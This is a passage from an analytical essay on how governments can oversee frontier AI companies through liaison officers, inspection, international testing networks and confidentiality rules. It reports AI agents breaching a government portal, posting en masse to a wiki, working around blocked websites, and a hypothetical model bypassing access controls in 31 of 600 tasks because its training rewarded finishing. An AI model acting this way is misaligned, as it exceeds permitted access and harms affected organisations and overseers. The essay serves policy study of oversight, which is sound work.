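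The hearing also gave some idea of how much work it takes to find such cases. OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving misaligned agents. It was spending over US$500,000 a day on AI models to help search about 50 petabytes (50 million gigabytes) of data. An officer without access to the company's systems could not do such a search. Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told the same hearing that his company was not aware of any incidents involving Australian government websites. How reassuring that is depends on how thoroughly Anthropic had looked for them.

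Both companies conceded that they currently decide for themselves whether to report such incidents, according to ČT24's *Austrálie zpřísní dohled nad umělou inteligencí, reaguje na incident spojený s OpenAI*, a Czech television report based on Reuters. Both said they would welcome a legal duty to do so. OpenAI has promised to notify affected parties immediately and send them regular updates, which is a clear improvement on its conduct in August but remains the company's own policy.

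The committee wrote to the prime minister on 12 October. Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) reports that the committee wanted independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents. On 10 November, the government said it would legislate to make frontier developers notify it of incidents "rapidly", allow independent evaluation and answer to a new regulator. *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Piper Alderman, notes that the announcement did not define an incident or set a deadline for reporting one. The government plans to introduce a bill in 2027.

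According to the same firm's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), the committee's final report proposed embedded evaluators with "employee-like access". It suggested that companies training their models abroad could meet the same requirements through the network of safety institutes. The committee also wanted to stop regulators from penalising companies on the basis of mandatory disclosures about possible unauthorised activity, although regulators could still investigate independently. In terms of the Bayes example, this protection would make honesty less risky for a company, and penalties for silence would further discourage concealment.

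None of these measures creates a government liaison officer. If the notification duty becomes law, it will probably do more than an officer could to make companies report. An officer could still make sure the notice reaches someone who understands it.

### Military observers in East Germany

During the Cold War, small teams of soldiers learned a great deal even though their host tried hard to restrict what they saw. Britain and the Soviet Union agreed in September 1946 to exchange military liaison missions in occupied Germany. France and the United States signed similar agreements with the Soviets in April 1947. The three Western missions worked from Potsdam, just outside Berlin, and the Soviets kept three of their own in West Germany. The missions lasted until German reunification in 1990.

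The military liaison missions were small. The Soviets accredited 31 people for Britain, 18 for France and 14 for the United States. Their official job was to maintain contact between the military commanders. The American agreement gave members freedom to travel without escort or supervision anywhere except places where military units were based. Both sides soon used that freedom to gather intelligence.

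Western crews of two or three drove around East Germany in marked cars, unarmed and often followed by the secret police. The Soviets closed large areas to them permanently and others temporarily, for example during exercises. But a new closure was a clue that something was about to happen there. Crews could also wait beside the roads and railways outside a closed area, because tanks had to come out eventually.

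The crews photographed new weapons, recorded which units were where, and searched the rubbish that Soviet troops left behind after exercises. In 1980 and 1981, when the West feared that the Soviet Union would invade Poland, they looked for signs that divisions in East Germany were preparing to move. A report of nothing unusual was quite informative, because a large army would have struggled to leave without using roads and railways that the crews could watch. This corresponds to a low q in the Bayes example.

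The work was dangerous. In March 1984, an East German truck rammed a French mission car and killed a crew member, Philippe Mariotti. A year later, a Soviet sentry shot and killed an American officer, Major Arthur Nicholson, near a tank shed at Ludwigslust. The two governments disagreed over whether he had been in a restricted area, but both kept their missions, partly because expelling the other's observers would have meant losing their own.

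An AI company is harder to watch from outside, because a model can move between data centres through a cable, where an officer waiting by the road can't see it. She can still notice that a team has moved to a locked floor, much as the crews noticed a new closure. She also depends much more on goodwill than the crews did, and a company that found her searching its rubbish would end the post immediately.

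The exchange of missions is the part most worth copying. A company has no observers to lose when it sends an officer home, so the government should give it something comparable, such as a named contact in the government's cyber agency and early warnings about hackers. Both arrangements should end together, so that the company would lose something useful by sending the officer home.

### When a channel passes for oversight

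The main danger of a post without inspection is that people mistake it for oversight. A minister asked in parliament whether anyone is watching a company can truthfully reply that the government has an officer there, and most listeners will assume that the officer can see what the models are doing. The company can mention the officer in its publicity, and legislators may then feel less need for a disclosure law. In the illustrative numbers, people would act as though the chance of a hidden problem were 2% when it was still 8%.

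Outsiders with far better access have run into a version of this problem. On 9 September 2026, US Senator Richard Blumenthal wrote to OpenAI about METR and Redwood Research's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. His letter (Senator Blumenthal's office, 2026) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI had dictated the terms and allowed data from only one week. Researchers later found nearly 20,000 posts, which suggested to Blumenthal that the agents' operation was broader than OpenAI had acknowledged. METR had been open about what it could not examine, but someone who knew only that independent experts had investigated could easily have thought the matter was settled.

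Defenders of the post can reply that a channel is useful in a crisis even if the officer verifies nothing. If a model gets into a hospital network at night, the government needs to reach someone who can switch it off, and that person needs to know that the call really comes from the government. The two sides have to arrange this beforehand. The United States and China have announced a channel for AI incidents, although they trust each other far less than most governments trust a developer.

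This reply is convincing for incidents that the company knows about and wants help with, as OpenAI eventually did in the Medicare case, but not for problems that the company hides or hasn't noticed. The post is therefore worth having if it is cheap and the government keeps asking for inspection. Ministers should turn it down if they would accept it as a substitute for testing or a disclosure law.

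A few precautions would make the confusion less likely. The sending body could call her an "incident contact", which is more accurate than "safety observer". She could open every report by stating that she has examined no systems. The agreement could forbid the company from citing her presence as evidence that its models are safe. Once a year, someone outside her office should also ask what the government would demand from the company if she weren't there.

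### Partial substitutes for inspection

A government that cannot inspect a company's systems can still get some evidence. The most familiar method is remote testing, in which an institute questions a model over the internet without sending anyone to the company. Xinhua reports that the Australian committee wanted companies to be allowed to train models in the country only if they let the country's security agencies see new ones early. Testers could then find out whether a model tends to work around a blocked website, provided that they got the internal version with the same safeguards missing, but testing would not reveal that an agent had already done so on 18 June.

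Employees may know about such an event. At least one team at OpenAI knew of the Medicare breach by 12 August. A protected disclosure is a report to an authority made with legal protection against retaliation, such as dismissal or a lawsuit. It is most useful when managers are hiding something. Staff who think the company is about to notify the victim will probably wait, so stronger protection might not have shortened the delay that August.

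In Britain, the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists whistleblower protection, mandatory incident reporting and statutory access to models as gaps to fill. Without that protection, an engineer who confides in a liaison officer over lunch takes nearly all the risk. The officer should explain this before the engineer says anything they can't take back.

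Some of the best evidence may be outside the company. Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on the German wiki, which had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. They rebuilt the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history, according to SiliconANGLE. They did not need access to OpenAI's systems. But somebody has to look at such records, and Services Australia might never have found the traces of its own breach without OpenAI's email.

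Outside records of computing purchases, such as chip orders, data centre leases and electricity contracts, can also show that a company is preparing a large training run, sometimes months ahead. They don't show how the resulting model behaves, and much of the capacity may be for serving customers. Still, they can help an officer choose her questions. If a company says it is training nothing new but has just leased a second data centre, she can ask what the building is for and record how long the company takes to answer.

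## Posts to other governments, and how trust between them is built

A government with no frontier developer on its territory may have nobody to ask about a new data centre or a late launch. Posting an official to a government that already has access to developers is more realistic than placing one inside an American company, because a developer with customers in dozens of countries has little reason to host an officer from each.

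The liaison officer's information is second-hand. Suppose American developers have ten serious problems with their models in a year (all numbers here are invented). The American testing center hears of six, because its agreements are voluntary and it mostly sees nearly finished models. Its terms with the companies let it tell a foreign official about three of those. The officer is away when one of the three comes up, so he reports two. His ministry would be wrong to conclude that there were only two problems.

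Sending a better officer would raise the figure from two to three at most. To raise it further, the government has to persuade the host to change its terms with the companies, for example by adding a clause that lets the center share findings with named allies. Ministers should negotiate this change, ideally before the officer leaves.

Second-hand reports can also seem better confirmed than they are. If officials in London, Washington and Brussels all tell a liaison officer that a model is safe, all three may be repeating the same briefing from the developer. The officer should therefore ask who examined the model and write the answer next to each finding in his report.

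A visiting officer would probably learn more about testing at the British institute than at the American center, because the institute has a far larger budget and has tested models from several American developers. An officer in Washington would be closer to the companies and to the officials who can put pressure on them, but the White House's influence over the center makes it harder to predict how willing the center would be to share. For a country like Australia, whose institute already has a partnership with Britain's, London looks like the better first post.

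### Britain and the United States

Britain and the United States have gone further than most countries in building this kind of trust. On 1 April 2024, Michelle Donelan and the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, signed a memorandum under which the two countries' AI safety institutes would develop common testing methods, share information and carry out at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model, though it gave neither institute any power over companies.

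Haven reports that the British institute shared test results with its American counterpart in the summer of 2024. The two institutes then each tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, compared results, and published joint reports that November and December. Testers used methods that were already public and got past the Claude model's safeguards in most cases.

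Neither government appears to have announced an end to the 2024 memorandum, but both institutes have since changed their names and priorities, and it is unclear what remains in force. In September 2025, the two countries signed a wider Technology Prosperity Deal, which mentioned exchanging talent between the institutes. The United States suspended work on that deal in December 2025 during a trade dispute.

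The testing has continued. Verdict's *Anthropic suspends Fable 5, Mythos 5 access for foreign nationals* reports that the British institute and US government agencies tested the safeguards of Anthropic's Fable 5 in the weeks before its launch in June 2026. But Britain's access came from Anthropic, and if the company withdrew it, the memorandum would not oblige the American center to replace it. A country that relies on Britain for information therefore also relies on Britain's relations with the developers.

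### Results that two institutes can compare

Institutes can't pool their findings until they know whether a difference between two test scores comes from the models or from the testers. Suppose the British institute finds that a model answers 62% of a set of chemistry questions correctly, and the American center gets 70% with the same model and different questions of the same kind. The standard error, a measure of how much a score varies by chance, is

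√(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the share of correct answers and n is the number of questions. With 200 questions each and a true rate of about 66%, the standard error of each score is about 3.3 percentage points, and that of the difference between them is about 4.7. A gap of eight points could easily be luck. With 2,000 questions each, the standard error of the difference falls to about 1.5 points, and luck becomes a very poor explanation. The institutes would then have to look for a difference in method, such as the wording of the prompts or the number of attempts they allowed.

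The main forum for this work began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its ten founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025 the UK government announced, in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, that the network had become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The network still had the same ten members when it met in Seoul in 2026.

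The network's first joint test was deliberately modest. Singapore AISI's *A pilot testing exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* describes how American, British and Singaporean teams tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in October and November 2024. They used three public sets of questions, covering school mathematics, reading comprehension and general knowledge in many languages, and ran the model on two testing platforms, Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot. The teams met weekly and recorded every choice they made, including how much randomness they allowed in the model's answers and how long those answers could be. These notes were more useful than the scores, because they let the teams discuss how their methods had affected the results.

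Singapore, Japan and Britain led a second exercise, on safety in different languages, which the network presented in Paris in February 2025. *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, describes the exercise's aim as working towards common best practices for testing. The testers put more than 6,000 newly translated prompts to two openly available models in ten languages, including Kiswahili, Malay and Telugu. Safeguards held up better in some languages than in others, and automatic graders did not always agree with human reviewers. A government whose citizens mostly speak Telugu should therefore be wary of an American safety result in English. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, lists every member of the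 network except the United States as a participant.

The third exercise, published in July 2025, tested AI agents, which can plan and carry out tasks with software tools. *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains*, from the same Australian department, lists the subjects as leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. The EU AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). Participants focused more on problems of method than on the models' scores. That was reasonable, because an agent can fail a task when a website is down or a tool is badly set up, and a tester might mistake the failure for a lack of ability.

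In July 2026, the network published its first guide to best practice, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). Under the guide, evaluators should always use the same scoring criteria and graders when they compare models, but they can vary the prompts more freely. If they want to find the most a model can do, using a prompt that suits one model may lead them to badly underestimate another. Evaluators who adjust their prompts during an evaluation should record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results.

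The guide leaves out much of what a worried government would most like to know, including attacks on safeguards, tests of agents, studies of how far a model helps a human user, and how to interpret results. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says the network will turn to agents next. For now, the officer's ministry could get a comparable score and still not know whether to worry about it. The officer can help by asking the testers what result would have alarmed them.

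### From joint tests to secrets

These exercises used openly available models and public questions, or dealt mainly with method, so they required little trust. A government takes a bigger risk when it shares an unpublished weakness in a model that millions of people use. Sharing is easier when an official from the other government has worked in its institute for some months, because his hosts have seen how he handles smaller secrets.

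A sensible host would start a liaison officer on a joint test of a public model. If that goes well, he could move on to an older closed model, and later see a draft report. The officer also gives his hosts someone to complain to. If a confidential result appears in a newspaper in his home capital, they can ask him that morning how it got there, and his answer will influence whether they show him another.

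Some information should stay secret even between friendly governments. In a paper summarised by UK AISI, Canada's institute recommends being open about a test's purpose and method but withholding sensitive material, such as questions about biological weapons or details of successful attacks on safeguards. For most purposes, the officer does not need the questions. He could report, for example, that a model gave useful help with 14 of 60 dangerous tasks and that the company has fixed nine of those cases. That would be enough for his ministry to decide whether to ask for more.

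The host institute may also lack the right to share a finding. If a developer supplied it in confidence, originator control requires the institute to get the developer's permission before passing it on. An institute should ask for that permission when it signs its testing agreement, since a developer is less likely to grant it during an embarrassing incident.

### Police officers in The Hague

Police forces solved part of this problem by putting their liaison officers in the same building. Europol, the EU's police agency, hosts more than 250 of them at its headquarters in The Hague. Each member state sends at least one, and partners such as the United States have officers there too.

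With few exceptions, a liaison officer at Europol remains subject to the law of the country that sent him and takes instructions from its national unit. He does not become Europol staff. If a German officer wants to know who owns a Dutch van seen near a robbery in Cologne, he can't search the Dutch police database himself. He asks his Dutch colleague down the corridor, who checks whether Dutch law allows an answer, gets it from the Netherlands and sends it over a secure network. Both countries keep control of their files, and the request avoids a week's delay.

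Safety institutes could copy this cheaply. Each member of the network could send an officer to a shared office in London, since Britain already coordinates the network. If an AI agent broke into a government portal in Canberra, the Australian officer could ask nine colleagues within hours whether anything similar had happened in their countries. Several small countries might each hold one piece of evidence about the same model.

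The comparison with police liaison is weaker for information about developers. Every police force sometimes needs help from abroad, so a Dutch officer who helps another force can expect help later. Most of what institutes want to know about unreleased models is held in one or two countries, so institutes elsewhere would have less to offer in return.

### Supervisors of the same bank

Bank supervisors face a similar imbalance. A large bank has its headquarters in one country and branches or subsidiaries in many others. The home authority supervises the whole group, while host authorities watch the parts in their own countries and worry about what they can't see. The home authority brings the host authorities together in a college of supervisors, where they share information about the bank and plan their work.

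The Bank of Credit and Commerce International shows the risk of relying on a college of supervisors alone. It had holding companies in Luxembourg and the Cayman Islands but was largely run from London, so no authority effectively supervised the whole bank. Several supervisors formed a college for it in the late 1980s, but this did not make any one of them responsible for the whole group. They did not shut the bank until July 1991, after years of enormous fraud.

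Colleges became much more common after the 2008 financial crisis, when the G20 governments called for every major international bank to have one. In the EU, colleges also have to make some decisions. Home and host supervisors must try to agree within four months on how much capital a group and its subsidiaries need. If they fail, the home authority decides for the group and each host authority decides for its own subsidiary, though any of them can first ask the European Banking Authority to mediate. Even a small host authority therefore has some bargaining power, because the home authority cannot simply overrule it.

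The American center might chair a college for OpenAI, for example, with the British, Japanese and Australian institutes and the EU AI Office as hosts. The company could give one thorough briefing instead of a dozen thin ones, and the members would notice if it told the Japanese institute something different from what it told the EU AI Office. A country without AI developers could send its liaison officer as its representative.

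But the home authority would be unusually weak, because the American center, unlike the EU AI Office, cannot demand documents. The college would probably need to require the center to tell the other members when a company refuses its requests. Otherwise, members might assume that the authority closest to the company had seen everything, much as they might have with the bank.

### Inspectors at the missile plants

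American and Soviet inspectors lived beside missile factories in each other's countries from 1988, when their governments trusted each other very little. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, signed in December 1987, banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet plant at Votkinsk, west of the Urals, had assembled one of the banned missiles, the SS-20. It continued to assemble the SS-25, a permitted missile whose first stage looked much like the SS-20's from the outside.

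The Americans wanted to be sure that nobody was shipping SS-20s disguised as SS-25s. The treaty let them station up to 30 inspectors at Votkinsk for as long as 13 years. In return, the Soviet Union could station up to 30 at a plant in Magna, Utah, which had made rocket motors for the American Pershing II missile.

The American inspectors watched the factory's exits but could not wander around inside. They measured vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile. They could x-ray railway wagons to check an agreed part of the missile inside, and look into an opened canister up to eight times a year. The Americans could therefore learn whether banned missiles were leaving the factory, which was the only question that mattered under the treaty, without seeing the rest of the missile's design.

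Even this precise arrangement led to disputes. In March 1990, Soviet officials sent out several missiles without letting the Americans x-ray them, because the two sides disagreed about how the machine should work. They settled the dispute, and the inspections continued until 2001, as scheduled in the treaty. The Soviets had a good reason to keep the arrangement going because they had their own inspectors in Utah.

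| Precedent | What each side can get | Why it keeps working | Closest use in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europol | Answers that the other country's law allows | Every force needs favours | Institutes comparing incidents |
| Banking college | Information about one firm, and sometimes a say in decisions | Home and host authorities each control part of the firm | Oversight of one developer with users in many countries |
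| INF plants | A few measurements fixed by treaty | Each side has inspectors to lose | Checks between rivals |

For allies, a mixture of Europol and a banking college seems the best model. The missile plants are a more useful comparison for the United States and China, although their method would be hard to apply to AI. A missile has to leave the plant by a gate, and both sides can measure its length. Nobody has yet found an equally simple measurement that separates a dangerous model from a harmless one. Two rivals could perhaps count the chips in an agreed data centre, but they would learn little about what the chips were doing.

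### When the host cuts off access

An ally can lose access to a model suddenly. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US export-control directive to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by "any foreign national, whether inside or outside ...", as quoted in Mint's *Anthropic ‘abruptly’ disables Fable 5, Mythos 5*. The order expressly included Anthropic's own foreign employees.

Anthropic switched the models off for all customers. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the ban the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model. The government was concerned about a possible way around the safeguards limiting Fable 5's use for certain cybersecurity tasks. Anthropic considered the weakness narrow and said officials had offered only verbal evidence of it. The models were back within three weeks,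 and Business Standard confirmed in August that the ban had been temporary.

As quoted, the order contained no exception for allied officials. A British tester is a foreign national, so on a plain reading she would have lost access to the model whose safeguards her institute had just helped test. It is not publicly known whether the Commerce Department applied the order to such testers or exempted them. Even a foreign liaison officer working at the American center in Washington would have faced the same uncertainty.

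A sending government should therefore ask for a written licence before the post begins. The licence should name the officer and the institute he reports to, cover future models, and state what happens to a test in progress if a new order arrives. The United States could still revoke it, but a company's lawyers would at least have a document to consult if an order came at short notice. The officer's institute should also keep its notes and test questions at home, so that it can continue testing other models if it loses access.

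The hosts also have worries, especially about spying. Allies spy on one another. Documents leaked in 2013, for example, indicated that the US National Security Agency had targeted Angela Merkel's mobile phone. An officer would find it hard to take away a large model's weights, but one who is an engineer could remember a useful training method after reading two pages about it.

Hosts can reduce this risk by supplying the officer's computer, keeping a record of the files he opens and holding the most sensitive papers in a reading room. The record also protects the officer, since it may show that he never opened a document that later leaked. The sending government should promise that he has no intelligence role, and keep that promise. A cautious host will ask whether he has one, because the military missions in Cold War Germany did so much spying.

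An unequal exchange can also end a post. If the American center shares ten findings a year and receives only thanks, its staff will eventually turn to other work. Countries without AI developers still have things to offer. Kenyan testers can check whether safeguards work in Kiswahili, and Australia can supply the logs of a portal that an American AI agent has broken into. A small country could also lend two good engineers to an American center that is short of staff, which might build more goodwill than a memorandum would.

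### Washington and Beijing

The United States and China face almost the opposite difficulty. Both have frontier developers, so each has a great deal to tell the other but also many reasons to withhold it.

China and the United States held their first AI dialogue in September 2026, during trade talks in the United States, according to China's commerce ministry in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the dialogue. At the end of Xi Jinping's state visit that month, the two governments announced that they would continue the dialogue and set up a channel for incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints both official texts, which are nearly identical, though the White House wrote "super intelligence" where Beijing wrote "AI".

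Neither text defined "incident". In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu wondered whether the word covered a stolen model, an intrusion or a market crash, and who would staff each end of the line. The researcher Christopher LaRoche warned that if AI agents from one country got into the other's sensitive infrastructure, it was unclear how the first country's government would show that it had not ordered an attack.

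Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, because it cannot warn the other about incidents it doesn't know about. The two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other, and would probably need technical staff. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected them to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital.

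Those staff would be the closest equivalent to liaison officers between the rivals, even if they never left their own capitals. They would need to rehearse, probably more often than an officer at a company would. Washington and Moscow tested their Cold War hotline every hour, partly so that operators would notice immediately if it failed. In a first message, the staff could name the affected systems and say whether the agent is still running, without revealing how the model works.

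Later meetings added little to the public record. On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese account of the meeting included a pledge of greater cooperation on AI, but the leaders announced no major breakthrough (The Straits Times, *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*).

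Bessent later told CNBC that they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement after the talks included this, and neither government has explained how it would check that the other was complying. An inspector would therefore have no text or measurement to check compliance against.

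The next round of the AI dialogue was set for 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. The rivalry continued. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the modest results of the September summit might already be close to the most that relations allow, but he thought that talking could still help each side understand the risks.

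Private groups can sometimes talk more freely. In October 2026, a delegation from Concordia AI, a safety organisation based in Beijing, briefed technical staff at OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters on China's approach to AI safety. *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks* (Maxwell, 2026) relays Politico's account of the trip, during which the delegation also met companies in New York and Washington. Kwan Yee Ng, who runs Concordia's international work, said American researchers particularly wanted to know whether China would consider slowing down if the United States did. They also asked how seriously Chinese companies and researchers took the risks.

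Engineers can ask a visitor from Concordia such questions without causing a diplomatic incident, and learn which Chinese researchers to read or contact. But Concordia can't commit the Chinese government to anything, and Americans get its impression of Chinese companies second-hand. An American official who wanted to use that impression should ask Concordia which companies it had spoken to and what it had seen for itself.

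## Reporting, confidentiality and who can act

An official who learns something important, whether from Concordia or from a developer's own records, still has to get it to someone who can act on it. Other people can delay, weaken or block the finding before it gets there.

Suppose a liaison officer at an American developer is reading about a new training method that gives a model extra reward for finishing long programming tasks without asking for help. The method has made the model much better at programming, but in 31 of the 600 practice tasks she checked, the model bypassed an access control to finish. The method is one of the company's most valuable secrets and also the best explanation of why the model bypasses access controls.

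### From the officer's notes to the minister

The liaison officer should write a note the same day, separating what she read, what staff told her and what she inferred. At this stage nobody else can change the finding unless she writes on a company laptop, where the company may be able to read her notes and can keep them when she leaves. Her contract should therefore let her use a device owned by her institute. If staff helped her, she should refer to them by number and leave the list of names at home.

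The liaison officer should usually show the company her facts before she reports. Staff may explain, for example, that some of the access controls were decoys, built to see whether the model would attack them. But the company can also stall by asking for another fortnight to investigate. Five working days is enough for 31 cases, and she should then send the report to her government with or without the company's reply. If the company changes the training method in the meantime, she can add this to the report, but she should still describe what she found. She should skip the check if she suspects that somebody would delete the logs.

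The officer's superiors at her institute can alter her finding. A busy official may turn 31 break-ins in 600 tasks into "occasional unauthorised actions", and the next official may cut the sentence because the minister wants a single page. The officer can't prevent summaries, but she can ask to see the version the minister will get and to have her original attached.

### Passing the finding on

The institute will probably want to share the information with the national cyber agency, and perhaps with an allied government whose hospitals use the model. Under originator control, the company can block both disclosures because it supplied the information in confidence. If a report combines information from three developers, the institute needs consent from all three, so the most cautious company in effect decides how much anyone else can read.

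Intelligence services take the same rule very seriously. Binyam Mohamed, a British resident whom the United States had held at Guantánamo Bay, went to court in London over his alleged torture. The British government refused to publish seven paragraphs summarising what American officials had told it about his treatment. It argued that the information was American and that the United States might share less in future. In February 2010, the Court of Appeal ordered publication, partly because an American court had already made findings about his treatment public. In 2013, Parliament restricted the courts' power to order such disclosures.

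A developer's lawyers will therefore know that a government's promise of secrecy may not bind its judges. The developer is less likely to refuse permission if the institute asks, in its testing agreement, to share only conclusions, not methods, with a short list of named agencies.

### When the evidence is also a secret

Other rules apply to the training method at the same time.

| Rule | What it covers | Who decides | Effect on the training method |
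|---|---|---|---|
| Originator control | Information supplied in confidence | The supplier | The institute needs the company's consent to pass it on |
| Trade-secret law | Information that is valuable because it is secret and that the owner tries to keep secret | A court | An official who publishes it risks a lawsuit and, in some countries, prosecution |
| Classification | Information whose release could harm national security | Authorised officials | Only people with clearance and a need to know can read it |
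| Freedom-of-information law | Records that public bodies hold | The public body first, then a regulator or court | Anyone can request the report, though the institute can often withhold the method |

These rules can easily conflict. Officials might classify the officer's report because a hostile state could use the method to train a good hacker. The company's engineers, who have to fix the model, might then lack the clearance to read it. American rules forbid officials from classifying information to hide a mistake or avoid embarrassment, but outsiders can hardly check the motive without reading the document.

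Freedom-of-information law favours disclosure but has large exceptions. In Britain, officials must weigh the public interest before they withhold something merely because it would harm a company's commercial interests, and the Information Commissioner can overrule them. The American exemption for trade secrets and confidential business information has no such test. Federal employees also commit a crime if they disclose trade secrets without legal authority, so an American official cannot simply release the training method, even if they think the public ought to know about it. Even so, a developer may hesitate to put anything in writing for an officer. The law would usually protect the document, but the Australian messages about the Medicare breach became public through parliament.

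Intelligence agencies often deal with such conflicts by writing a less sensitive version of a report, known as a tear line, that omits sources and methods. The liaison officer's version could read: "In 31 of 600 practice tasks, the model got past an access control. Its training had rewarded this." The exact rewards would go in an annex for a few named readers. The less sensitive version would be enough for a minister who trusts the officer, but a sceptical expert would want the annex, which a rival developer would also want.

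### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR had to write this kind of report in autumn 2026. It wanted to know whether Anthropic was improving its models faster than before, how much of any speed-up came from AI itself, and whether anything was likely to slow progress down. If AI greatly speeds up AI research, dangerous abilities could appear before anyone has prepared for them.

METR's researchers worked on the question from 12 August to 29 October and published their findings on 5 November. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists what Anthropic gave them, including data on training and computing power, results from unreleased models and interviews with staff. They also saw Anthropic's analyses of the speed-up and its forecasts for future models.

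They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. Benchmark scores alone gave 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. It attributed roughly 80% of the speed-up to AI but stressed that this estimate was very uncertain. On a simple reading, if the pace doubled and AI supplied 80% of the increase, Anthropic would have reached about 1.2 times the old pace without AI.

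METR's most dramatic evidence came from informal Slack polls, in which employees estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered this very weak evidence, because people had answered with little effort and a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same amount. It also saw no sign of a serious bottleneck in the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times and was not confident.

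Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, a much broader right than it has under its October agreement with METR's embedded team. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German republication of METR's text, says that METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk. It could also disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended substantially on the redacted material. Anthropic then removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

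METR responded with a table of the important evidence, showing what it could and could not discuss. The table or the rest of the text describes every redaction that mattered to METR's conclusions. A reader can therefore look up the evidence behind a conclusion and see how much of it was redacted.

METR's conclusion about speed holds up fairly well. Anthropic had published an estimate of 1.7 times with its Haiku 5.5 model, and METR's figure was higher because it included newer, unreleased models. The conclusion about bottlenecks is much harder to assess because Anthropic redacted the analysis, as thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR's estimate of the speed-up is therefore more trustworthy than its view of the coming year.

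The table can show that something important is missing, but not whether the missing evidence would make a reader more or less worried. METR found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered. Much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to fit it together, and another expert might have read it differently. METR acknowledged that the public had to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal for questions this important.

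Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would make the risks worse.

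The second argument is a serious one, because published methods for speeding up AI research would probably spread quickly. But the public can't tell how much of the redacted material described such methods and how much was merely embarrassing or commercially valuable, and Anthropic was planning to sell shares to the public later that month. A government liaison officer could help by reading the unredacted version and stating publicly whether she agreed with METR, without revealing anything Anthropic had removed.

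METR did something similar on the same day when it compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's finding that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration", which readers with only that version could not have known.

### Who controls the text

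Evaluators used to have much less freedom to publish. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* explains that METR did its early work on GPT-4 and Claude entirely under non-disclosure agreements and didn't regard it as meaningful oversight. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR first wrote a private report for each participating company. After the companies approved which non-public information it could disclose, METR wrote the public report.

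In September, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later. Both companies were more guarded at first in private negotiations. According to Reuters, they feared that evaluators would carry secrets to competitors. The two sides discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Having employees watch would make it almost impossible for evaluators to talk privately with an engineer. The ban is more reasonable for individuals, but so few organisations can do this work that applying it to whole organisations would leave some developers without a good evaluator.

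OpenAI told Reuters that it wasn't seeking to approve the full text of reports. It redacts confidential information as standard practice, and evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions. But Reuters saw a contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. If the company decides what is confidential under such a contract, an evaluator may be unable to explain its conclusions, even if it has full control over their wording.

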